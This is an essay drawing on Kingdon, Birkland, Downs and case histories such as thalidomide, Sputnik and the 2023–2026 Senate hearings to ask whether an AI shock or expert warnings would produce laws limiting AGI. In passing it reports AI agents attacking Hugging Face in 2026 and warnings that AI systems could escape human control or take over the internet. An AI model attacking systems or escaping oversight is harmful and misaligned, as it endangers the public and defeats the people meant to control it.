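The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington and published his account in 1984. He found that problems, proposals and the political mood develop more or less separately. A law can pass during a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Somebody still has to use the window, often an advocate who has promoted the same proposal for years and now presents it as the answer to the problem in the news.

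Public attention fades quickly, so a legislator who starts drafting after an accident may finish too late. Suppose attention halves every three months. Half of it would remain when a bill that takes three months passes, but only about 3% would remain for a bill that takes 15 months to write and pass. The halving time is invented, but any steady decline favours people who already have a draft.

Getting onto the agenda is also much easier than passing a law. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes how Herweg and colleagues divide Kingdon's window in two. In the "agenda window", a proposal gets serious consideration. In the "decision window", its supporters need votes, and opponents can use vetoes and party discipline against it. An AI accident could lead to dozens of hearings without producing a majority for a bill.

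The kind of alarm matters too. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff that compared attention to AI on social media and in Congress. Public attention led congressional attention on AI's economic effects, but not on its ethics. Fear of losing control of AGI doesn't fit neatly into either category, and Schiff didn't study whether attention in Congress produced laws. Still, the result suggests that fear for jobs would influence Congress more easily than more abstract fears.

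Critics say Kingdon's framework is so flexible that it is hard to test, so some scholars have derived predictions from it. Signé reports that Cairney and Zahariadis expect proposals to do better if they are technically workable and affordable, fit prevailing values and face little organised opposition. By those criteria, shared safety tests have far better prospects than a halt to AGI.

### Focusing events

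A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Kingdon coined the term, and Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out his definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must harm an identifiable place or group, or reveal that such harm is possible. Officials and the public must learn of it at almost the same time.

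COVID-19 dominated politics, but DeLeo and colleagues concluded that it did not fit this definition because experts had expected a pandemic and it spread over months. Steady progress in AI is similar in that respect. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closer to the definition, but most people could not see the harm.

A disaster helps people who want reform because it gives them evidence that existing policy has failed. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, ending a long deadlock in Congress. The Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990. It required double hulls on new tankers using American ports, and in 1992 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a similar rule for the world's fleet. Supporters of a global AI regime hope for a similar path. But shipowners needed access to American ports, whereas a Chinese laboratory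 can train a model without selling anything in the United States.

Few disasters have such far-reaching results. DeLeo and colleagues report research suggesting that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) calls his earlier theory incomplete at best. He now argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but doesn't guarantee a change in policy. Opponents also learn to delay a decision until people have calmed down and begun to consider the costs.

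The broadest test is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), which compared floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries with changes in disaster policy between 2007 and 2015. Policy improved in 63 countries, but it did not improve more in countries with more frequent or more severe disasters. The governments rated their own progress, which makes the data less reliable, and people used to floods may react less than people facing something new. Even so, the study is good evidence that worse disasters do not automatically bring better policy.

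### Why attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely concentrate on one domestic problem for long, even if it remains unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts and interest groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who also become confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. As people realise how much they would have to give up to solve it, they grow discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. Afterwards the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention.

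Downs expected this to happen with problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. AI partly fits, because few people have suffered serious harm from it, while many use it and some very rich companies sell it. But it is more exciting than most subjects of regulation, so it may hold attention longer. If AI put a large part of the population out of work, most people would have a personal reason to keep caring.

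What the alarm achieved can last after attention fades, because new agencies and programmes usually survive. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this part of the theory using 2,071 cases in which the American federal government created, replaced or closed an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In the areas they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it.

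The result suggests that a short period of alarm can have a long effect if it leaves an institution behind, although counting reorganisations does not show whether the agencies did any good. For AI, a permanent agency that could update its rules would probably be more useful than a ban designed for one year's models.

### When repetition makes a risk seem larger

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines this heuristic with an account of how beliefs spread. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim, the repetition makes it seem more plausible, and so more people repeat it. Some repeat it because they know little and trust what others seem to believe, while others have private doubts but want to avoid disapproval.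 Activists, companies and officials can all try to start a cascade that helps their cause.

A simplified version of the models that Kuran and Sunstein drew on shows how sensible people can end up with a false belief. Suppose people decide in turn whether a technology is dangerous. Each has one private piece of evidence, which is right two-thirds of the time, and can see what earlier people decided. Anyone who finds the overall evidence evenly balanced goes with their own piece. If the first two people agree, the third should copy them even if their own evidence points the other way, because two pieces outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same, even if the first two were wrong.

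The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two start afresh. The probability that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

This stays at one in five however many people take part. If a large group pooled its private evidence instead, it would almost never be wrong.

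The same arithmetic applies when a group wrongly decides that a dangerous technology is safe, so the theory is no reason to dismiss fear of AI. Kuran and Sunstein accept that alarm often does good by forcing people to discuss a neglected problem. Their examples of costly mistakes include the scares over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State and over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. They propose giving civil servants more protection from public pressure and creating a public database of scientific evidence about risks.

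In a later essay, *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) argued that law should follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgement. That is good advice for deciding whether apples are safe to eat, but there are no statistics on catastrophes caused by AGI. Officials protected from public pressure would have to rely on experts, who disagree with one another.

### Thalidomide and a bill that was ready

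In 1961 Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill that would weaken patents to lower drug prices and require companies to prove that their drugs worked. By June 1962, opponents in the Senate had removed much of it. On 15 July the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve a sedative called thalidomide. Pregnant women had taken it in other countries, and about 10,000 children had been born with severe defects, many without fully formed limbs. Congress then passed a stronger bill, which President Kennedy signed on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

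The 1962 law's main new requirement was proof that a drug was effective, which Kefauver already wanted. This had little to do with what made thalidomide dangerous. The drug worked as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the existing safety law. The new law also stopped companies from selling a new drug merely because the FDA had failed to object in time. The alarm helped Kefauver pass the parts of his bill that he could present as protecting patients, but the patent provisions did not survive.

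American drug safety law had a similar origin. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. A bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933, and a version that required companies to show that new drugs were safe became law in June 1938.

### Three Mile Island and a regulator that was ready

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but more than 100,000 people left the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year and demanded better training, equipment and emergency plans. By December, the industry had set up its own inspection body, because an accident at one nuclear company would hurt all the others.

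After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Congress passed some rules on emergency planning in 1980 but no major reform of nuclear safety law. It didn't need to, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could already refuse a licence. An AI accident could lead to controls just as quickly if an agency already had the power to refuse permission for large training runs. Without such an agency, legislators would have to create one and decide what it should do while public attention was fading.

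Orders for new reactors in the United States collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The commission authorised no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. People often blame the accident for the end of reactor building, but it probably deepened a decline that had already begun, as we would expect from Birkland's revised theory.

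### Dolly and the missing cloning ban

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dolly is in some ways a better parallel for an AI breakthrough than thalidomide or Three Mile Island, because nobody had been hurt and people feared what might come next. Within two weeks, President Clinton had barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it.

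Congress never passed a ban on human cloning, although hardly any of its members wanted scientists to clone babies. Some wanted to forbid all cloning of human embryos, while others wanted to allow it for medical research. The House passed the broader ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not. Several states passed their own laws, which differed in what they covered.

The results abroad were also uneven. The Council of Europe opened a treaty protocol against cloning human beings for signature in January 1998. Britain banned reproductive cloning in December 2001, less than three weeks after a court found a gap in its law. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty that year, but the dispute over embryo research divided governments too. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

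Nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a person, so patchy rules may be enough when few people want to do what the rules forbid. But human cloning offered little profit and no military advantage, whereas AGI might offer a lot of both. The failure in Congress is a more useful precedent, because people who fear AGI also disagree about whether to ban it, license it or punish its misuse. After a shock, they could argue over the scope of the law until the chance to pass one had gone.

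### Sandy Hook and a shock without a law

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The attack fitted every part of Birkland's definition, and polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. In April 2013 a bipartisan bill to extend the checks received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 that Senate procedure required.

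Public alarm makes legislators more active on guns. State legislatures consider 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting, according to The Conversation's *After mass shootings like Uvalde, national gun control fails*. But *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found no significant effect on the number of laws that tighten gun restrictions. Where Republicans control the legislature, the number of laws that loosen restrictions doubles.

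The same shooting can therefore convince one side that there are too many guns and the other that more people need them for protection. DeLeo and colleagues add that on bitterly disputed issues, each side tries to keep the other's explanation out of the debate. An analysis of more than 15,000 state firearm bills, described by ProMarket, suggests that politicians rarely switch sides. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, two Republican state representatives did back a higher minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles, but the bill died.

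Congress passed a modest gun law a month after the Uvalde school shooting, which included closer checks on buyers under 21. This fits the finding that pressure can build over several events, but the law came nearly ten years after Sandy Hook. An AI attack could divide politicians similarly, with some wanting to restrain AI companies and others wanting to build better defensive AI as fast as possible.

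### When alarm starts a race

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The satellite was harmless, but its launch suggested that a Soviet rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and science teaching. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from about $40 million in 1958 to about $134 million in 1959.

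There is strong evidence that Sputnik caused much of this. Federal aid to schools had been stuck in Congress for years, and Stewart McClure, a Senate aide, later recalled urging his chairman to link education with defence. Here, too, advocates had proposals ready when the alarm came, but these were for spending and competition. Politicians also warned of a "missile gap", but the United States turned out to have more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union. Despite the race, both superpowers signed a treaty in 1967 that banned nuclear weapons in orbit.

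AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, is often called China's Sputnik moment. It beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017, two months before the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that Lee's defeat had deeply affected Chinese politicians. But China had already announced a three-year AI programme in May 2016, and its officials were also watching American investment and strategy. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority, though it is hard to tell how different the plan would have been without it.

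South Korea is a clearer case. Within days of Lee's defeat, its government promised to invest about one trillion won, or $860 million, in AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Her statement is better evidence than timing alone that the match influenced the decision, though politicians' explanations of their own decisions are not always reliable.

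The case that DeepSeek started the American AI race is weaker. The Chinese company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call. Yet a congressional commission had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI two months earlier. OpenAI and its partners announced their $500 billion Stargate data centre project on 21 January, and Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January. All three events came before the market panic, and a project as large as Stargate must have taken months to prepare. DeepSeek gave supporters of racing a better argument, but the race had already begun. Its more direct effects included bans on using DeepSeek's products on government devices.

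Sputnik and Dolly the cloned sheep were both breakthroughs, but people responded differently because Sputnik came from a military rival and Americans thought they would be safer with their own rockets. Nobody thought Dolly meant they needed to clone people faster. People would probably treat a rival's AI breakthrough more like Sputnik. A breakthrough at home could still frighten voters into demanding limits, but it could also give the rival government a reason to speed up. Tan argues that even a shared disaster would not slow a race, and a breakthrough without a disaster seems even less likely to slow one.

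### Is law made in fear bad law?

Critics of regulating after a shock say that legislators regulate whatever is most visible. Upton Sinclair wrote his 1906 novel *The Jungle* to expose how Chicago's meat industry treated its workers, but readers were more disgusted by what it said about their food. Congress passed a meat inspection law within months and did little for the workers. If an AI system attacked a hospital, legislators might similarly pass a law about hospital computers and leave AI development unregulated.

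Established companies can also shape the law. The big meatpackers came to accept federal inspection, which reassured foreign buyers, and Congress made taxpayers pay for it. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues, who call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can define the problem, offer the solution and lobby for it. Frontier AI developers could have draft laws ready too, with licensing rules that they could easily afford and smaller competitors could not.

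Alarm can also lead legislators to pass laws too hastily. The Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later used one section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, until Congress ended the practice in 2015. The powers needed to enforce a halt to AGI would be at least as open to abuse. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs, although others disputed how much of the fall it had caused.

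A good law may also be weakened once public fear fades, because companies keep lobbying long after most voters have stopped paying attention. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and a Federal Reserve review listed weaker rules and supervision among the reasons.

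Supporters of acting after a shock reply that legislators might otherwise not act at all. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the oil law of 1990 all followed disasters and had been blocked beforehand. This is a good argument, but famous cases can make it seem stronger than it is. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) point out that some crises produce no significant regulation, and that Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a preceding crisis. They quote the complaint that the link between crisis and regulation is so widely accepted that it "remains virtually unexamined".

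The best way to avoid hasty laws is to do the work early. Congress could act within three months because Kefauver's committee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. Drafters can also limit the damage from mistakes by giving a law an end date. After Dolly, a federal bioethics commission recommended a cloning ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. An emergency limit on training runs could have a similar end date, even if a permanent agency enforced it.

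In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that AI policy will become harder to change as public perceptions and commercial interests settle, which is another reason to prepare early. They also argue that people who want regulation will lose influence if they quarrel in public. Preparation can greatly reduce haste and vague drafting, but it does much less to counter lobbying because companies can prepare too.

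### When should an AI shock lead to a law?

Comparing the American cases helps to separate the conditions.

| Shock | Clear victims or threat | Proposal ready | Opinion already deeply split | Major federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned medicine, 1937 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, to compete |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partly | No | Partly | No, but the regulator acted |
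| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dolly, 1997 | No | No agreed text | Yes | No |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Seven famous cases cannot prove a rule, and some of the entries are matters of judgement. But a ready proposal was clearly not enough after Sandy Hook, and broad agreement about the danger was not enough after Dolly. Together with the four theories, the cases suggest that an AI shock would be likely to produce a law limiting AGI development only if most of these conditions held:

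- The public can see or easily imagine the harm, and learns of it at about the same time as officials.
- People blame the way companies develop AI, and not just one careless firm, a criminal user or a foreign country.
- Supporters have already agreed on a text that covers development as well as use.
- Opposition has not become a matter of party loyalty, and no determined group of opponents can block the bill.
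- Legislators believe that the law will not simply hand the lead to a rival.
- Congress can vote, or an existing agency can act, before attention fades.

All six conditions may be unlikely to hold together, even if each is fairly likely. Using an invented figure, if each had a 70% chance of holding given that the ones before it held, the chance of all six would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Across five independent shocks with the same odds, the chance that at least one led to a law would be 47%. Real shocks are not independent, though. Repeated accidents could build pressure and give supporters time to improve their draft, but a split between the parties would persist from one accident to the next, as it has with guns.

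## How much does expert testimony move lawmakers?

Few legislators can judge for themselves whether an AI system is dangerous, so they depend on experts who can. These experts speak at hearings, write open letters, give private briefings and post warnings online. They can put a problem on the agenda, supply the content of a bill, or give politicians who already hold the same view an authority to cite. A senator who quotes a scientist may have looked for one who agreed, so the quotation doesn't show that the scientist changed the senator's mind.

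### Experts who agree across borders

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of expert influence in 1992. He described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share basic values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Governments that do not understand a problem turn to these networks for advice. Members advise several governments at once and take jobs in ministries and international agencies, so countries that distrust each other can end up with compatible policies.

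AI researchers largely agree on how to test an existing model, but not on how to tell whether a future one would escape control, and they want different policies. Their closest thing to a common body of knowledge is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads with advice from experts nominated by about 30 governments. It sets out evidence and disagreements but does not recommend particular policies, which makes it easy for governments to accept but also to ignore. The first full edition came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris AI summit failed to reach consensus.

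Some experts agree about the danger of AI across the most important divide, between the United States and China. In April 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, held a panel with two researchers from North American universities and two from China. One of the Chinese researchers, Xue Lan, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, and all four panellists agreed that such warnings were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Two people chosen by an American senator may not be representative of Chinese scientists, but Xue has a standing in Beijing that no American witness has.

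### What studies of legislators have found

Ban, Park and You (2022), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, compiled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that partisan considerations affect how much committees turn to outsiders and which ones they choose. In *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), they explain that committees are more open to expert analysis early in a bill's development, before members have a position to defend. Committees also replace some government witnesses with outside experts when different parties control Congress and the White House. Control will be divided this way from January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress.

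Experts who are invited to testify before Congress do not always get a serious hearing. *Scientists in Congress* examined how legislators questioned witnesses from universities and think tanks between 1997 and 2018. Members of both parties grandstanded more towards these witnesses, especially on polarised issues, and Republicans asked them fewer analytical questions than Democrats did. Similarly, *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) found that legislators mostly presented their own arguments in hearings on abortion, while witnesses did most of the arguing in hearings on genetically modified crops. Experts on AI will probably have less influence if AI becomes as partisan as abortion.

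These studies describe hearings but cannot show that testimony changed anyone's mind. Experiments can test that better. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters help to collect taxes. This raised the share of towns that used the letters by 10 percentage points, which is a large effect for a short briefing, though reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial.

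Evidence is less persuasive to people who have already taken sides. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on the performance of public and private services. The politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their views, and giving them more evidence made the bias worse.

In one experiment on AI policy, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some emails contained expert information and others told a story about a person. Both kinds attracted more interest than a plain message about the think tank, and the stories did about as well as the expert information. The experiment measured interest by whether legislators followed a link or signed up for an event, so it doesn't show whether the emails would affect their votes.

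### The chemists who warned about ozone

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory about CFCs. These gases are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the reaction, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Rowland and Molina called for an end to CFCs in spray cans and testified before a House subcommittee that December.

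Manufacturers replied that the theory was unproven. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, reviewed the theory and broadly supported it in 1976. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to regulate substances that threaten the ozone layer, and the government banned CFCs in most spray cans the following year. The two chemists had put the problem on the agenda, but officials relied on the Academy's review when they acted. It also helped that spray cans were easy to replace and that many consumers had already stopped buying them.

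Progress then stalled for several years, partly because the science became less alarming. The Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. Rowland kept warning people, with little effect on policy until British researchers reported the Antarctic hole in 1985. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol officially left the hole out of their discussions because nobody had yet proved what caused it.

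Haas credited the Montreal Protocol to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. The political scientist Karen Litfin disagreed in a 1994 book, arguing that the same evidence could have justified several policies and that the people who presented it to the negotiators shaped the choice. She has a good point, since scientific opinion was still unsettled when governments signed. But the negotiations would not have happened without the chemists' findings.

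Other scientists could test the ozone theory in laboratories and with balloons. No comparable test exists for the claim that AGI would escape human control, so a review by the Academy would probably end in a list of disagreements.

### The biologists who changed their minds

In July 1974, 11 scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines based on these rules in 1976.

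The guidelines did not bind private companies, so members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to regulate the research. By then many biologists, including some who had signed the 1974 letter, were lobbying against legislation. They feared rigid rules and local bans, because the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some research at Harvard for several months.

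They also had new evidence. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories were very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Stanley Cohen, one of the original signatories, reported that bacteria could combine foreign genes under conditions similar to those in nature. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September, and none of the bills passed.

Critics said the scientists had changed their position to protect their freedom, while the scientists said they had learned more about the risk. Both explanations are plausible, and the feared epidemics did not occur. Politicians had relied on the scientists' warnings, so they had little reason to continue once many of the same scientists withdrew them. Legislators who act on warnings from AI companies could see those warnings withdrawn too, as Kennedy did, and the companies would have far more money at stake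 than the biologists had.

### The Senate hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also called for a new agency, while IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules only for particular uses of AI. In July, Dario Amodei warned the same subcommittee that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two to three years. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified beside him.

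In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, drew on these hearings to publish a framework for a bill. It proposed an independent body to license advanced models, close to what Altman had suggested, but it did not become law. Altman later changed his position, and in May 2025 he agreed at another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He cited competition with China, not new evidence about safety as the biologists had when they switched sides.

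*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six of the subcommittee's hearings in 2023 and 2024. It concluded that the industry shaped how senators saw AI. About half the witnesses came from technology companies or had ties to them. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also dismissed a pause, saying it was not going to happen, although two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Bengio and Russell, had signed a letter asking for one.

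Leach shows that senators and companies often used the same arguments, but not that the senators got them from the companies. One of Leach's examples suggests that the senator did not get his argument from the company. Senator Cory Booker said in May that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, and the Nvidia witness whom Leach pairs with him didn't use the phrase until September.

### The Insight Forums

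Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow, so he organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first. Schumer said afterwards that everybody had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. That agreement was too vague to form the basis of a law. The forums led to a roadmap in May 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence.

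In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame the secrecy for the failure of AI bills in that Congress. Neither the press nor the public could assess what the executives said, so the public understood little about the proposals or why they were needed. They are right that a public record would have been useful. But the Blumenthal hearings were open and also failed to produce a law, so secrecy was probably not the main obstacle.

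### The warnings of 2026

After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter calling for the industry to slow down and the government to step in. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz report that the letter deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. They found almost no substantive response in Washington.

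The comparison with Einstein is less encouraging than the signatories may have hoped. In his 1939 letter, Einstein urged Roosevelt to support research that could lead to a bomb, and at first this produced only a committee with a tiny budget. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped write the letter, organised a petition in July 1945 asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused public terms of surrender, but Truman never saw it. Two cases prove little, but here a government at war had more use for scientists who offered it a weapon than for scientists who urged restraint.

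One resignation had more visible results than the 1,300 signatures. In early September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned online that it and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control. On 9 September Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a new regulatory agency and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session of Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The policy adviser Sam Silverman told the paper that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time, though that overlooks the hearings of 2023. Coxon, however, had just given up a job to speak, and the attack on Hugging Face had made the warning easier to believe.

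The burst of activity did not last. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September the talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, and that there would be no committee action before the election. The bill was also narrower than the warnings behind it, since it dealt with nuclear and biological threats, whereas Coxon had warned about companies losing control of AI itself.

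In his essay of 12 September calling for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay influenced his competitors more than the government. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027 over safety concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026), while Trump dismissed the warning. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies should police safety themselves and a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

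On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety with Trump. The warnings had probably made it awkward for the White House to do nothing, and an accord without legal force was the least demanding response available. Johnson promised "steady hands" that day but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

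Sanders convened a private briefing for senators on 16 September. The speakers were Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*). Sanders had billed the event as bipartisan, but only one Republican senator came, according to an NBC report cited by Fourlis (2026) in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*. There was no sworn testimony or transcript, so other senators could not easily check or use what Hinton had said.

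Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council in September, and the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk in October with witnesses from AI companies. Neither body could easily turn the warnings into limits on AGI. The United States and China can each veto binding Security Council resolutions, and a city cannot stop a company from training a model elsewhere. The New York hearing may matter more as practice for politicians who later reach higher office.

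Alexandr Wang's essay of 22 November mainly made it easier for people who already agreed with it to speak out. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it while calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders also called for action in response, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported, but he had announced a bill to ban superintelligence two months earlier. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that several bills and drafts, some bipartisan, were circulating in Congress in early December without agreement on their main ideas.

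### Can a witness with something to sell be believed?

Many of the best-known warnings come from people who run AI companies, and a warning can also advertise how powerful their products are. At a conference in September, Republican congressman Chip Roy asked whether executives like Amodei might "want to corner the market", CBS News reported in *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*.

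A simple calculation shows how much the source of a warning matters. Suppose a legislator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that AI is very dangerous. Let *a* be the chance that a witness would give a warning if the danger were real, and *b* the chance that the same witness would give one if it were not. After hearing the warning, the legislator should put the danger at

0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

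| Witness | Chance of warning if danger is real (*a*) | Chance of warning if it is not (*b*) | Legislator's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who gains from warnings | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Independent scientist | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Anyone invited because they would warn | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The figures are invented, but they show why testimony is less informative when witnesses are chosen for their views. A panel of people known to be alarmed can explain why they are worried, but a legislator learns nothing new from the fact that they are worried. The same is true of a panel known to be calm.

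The first row may be unfair to Amodei and Altman, since the slowdown they asked for would cost their companies money. However, they had not stopped developing AI. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, replied that companies frightened by their own unreleased models were free to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly criticized the companies, saying they must take responsibility for their own risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

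Both men have a point, but an executive can sincerely want a rule that binds everybody while refusing to stop alone.

People without a company to promote face suspicion too. Cruz and Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

### Predictions that went wrong

Past mistakes also make experts less credible. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The United States still has a shortage of radiologists. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Listeners who remember these cases may reasonably discount Hinton's "maybe a year".

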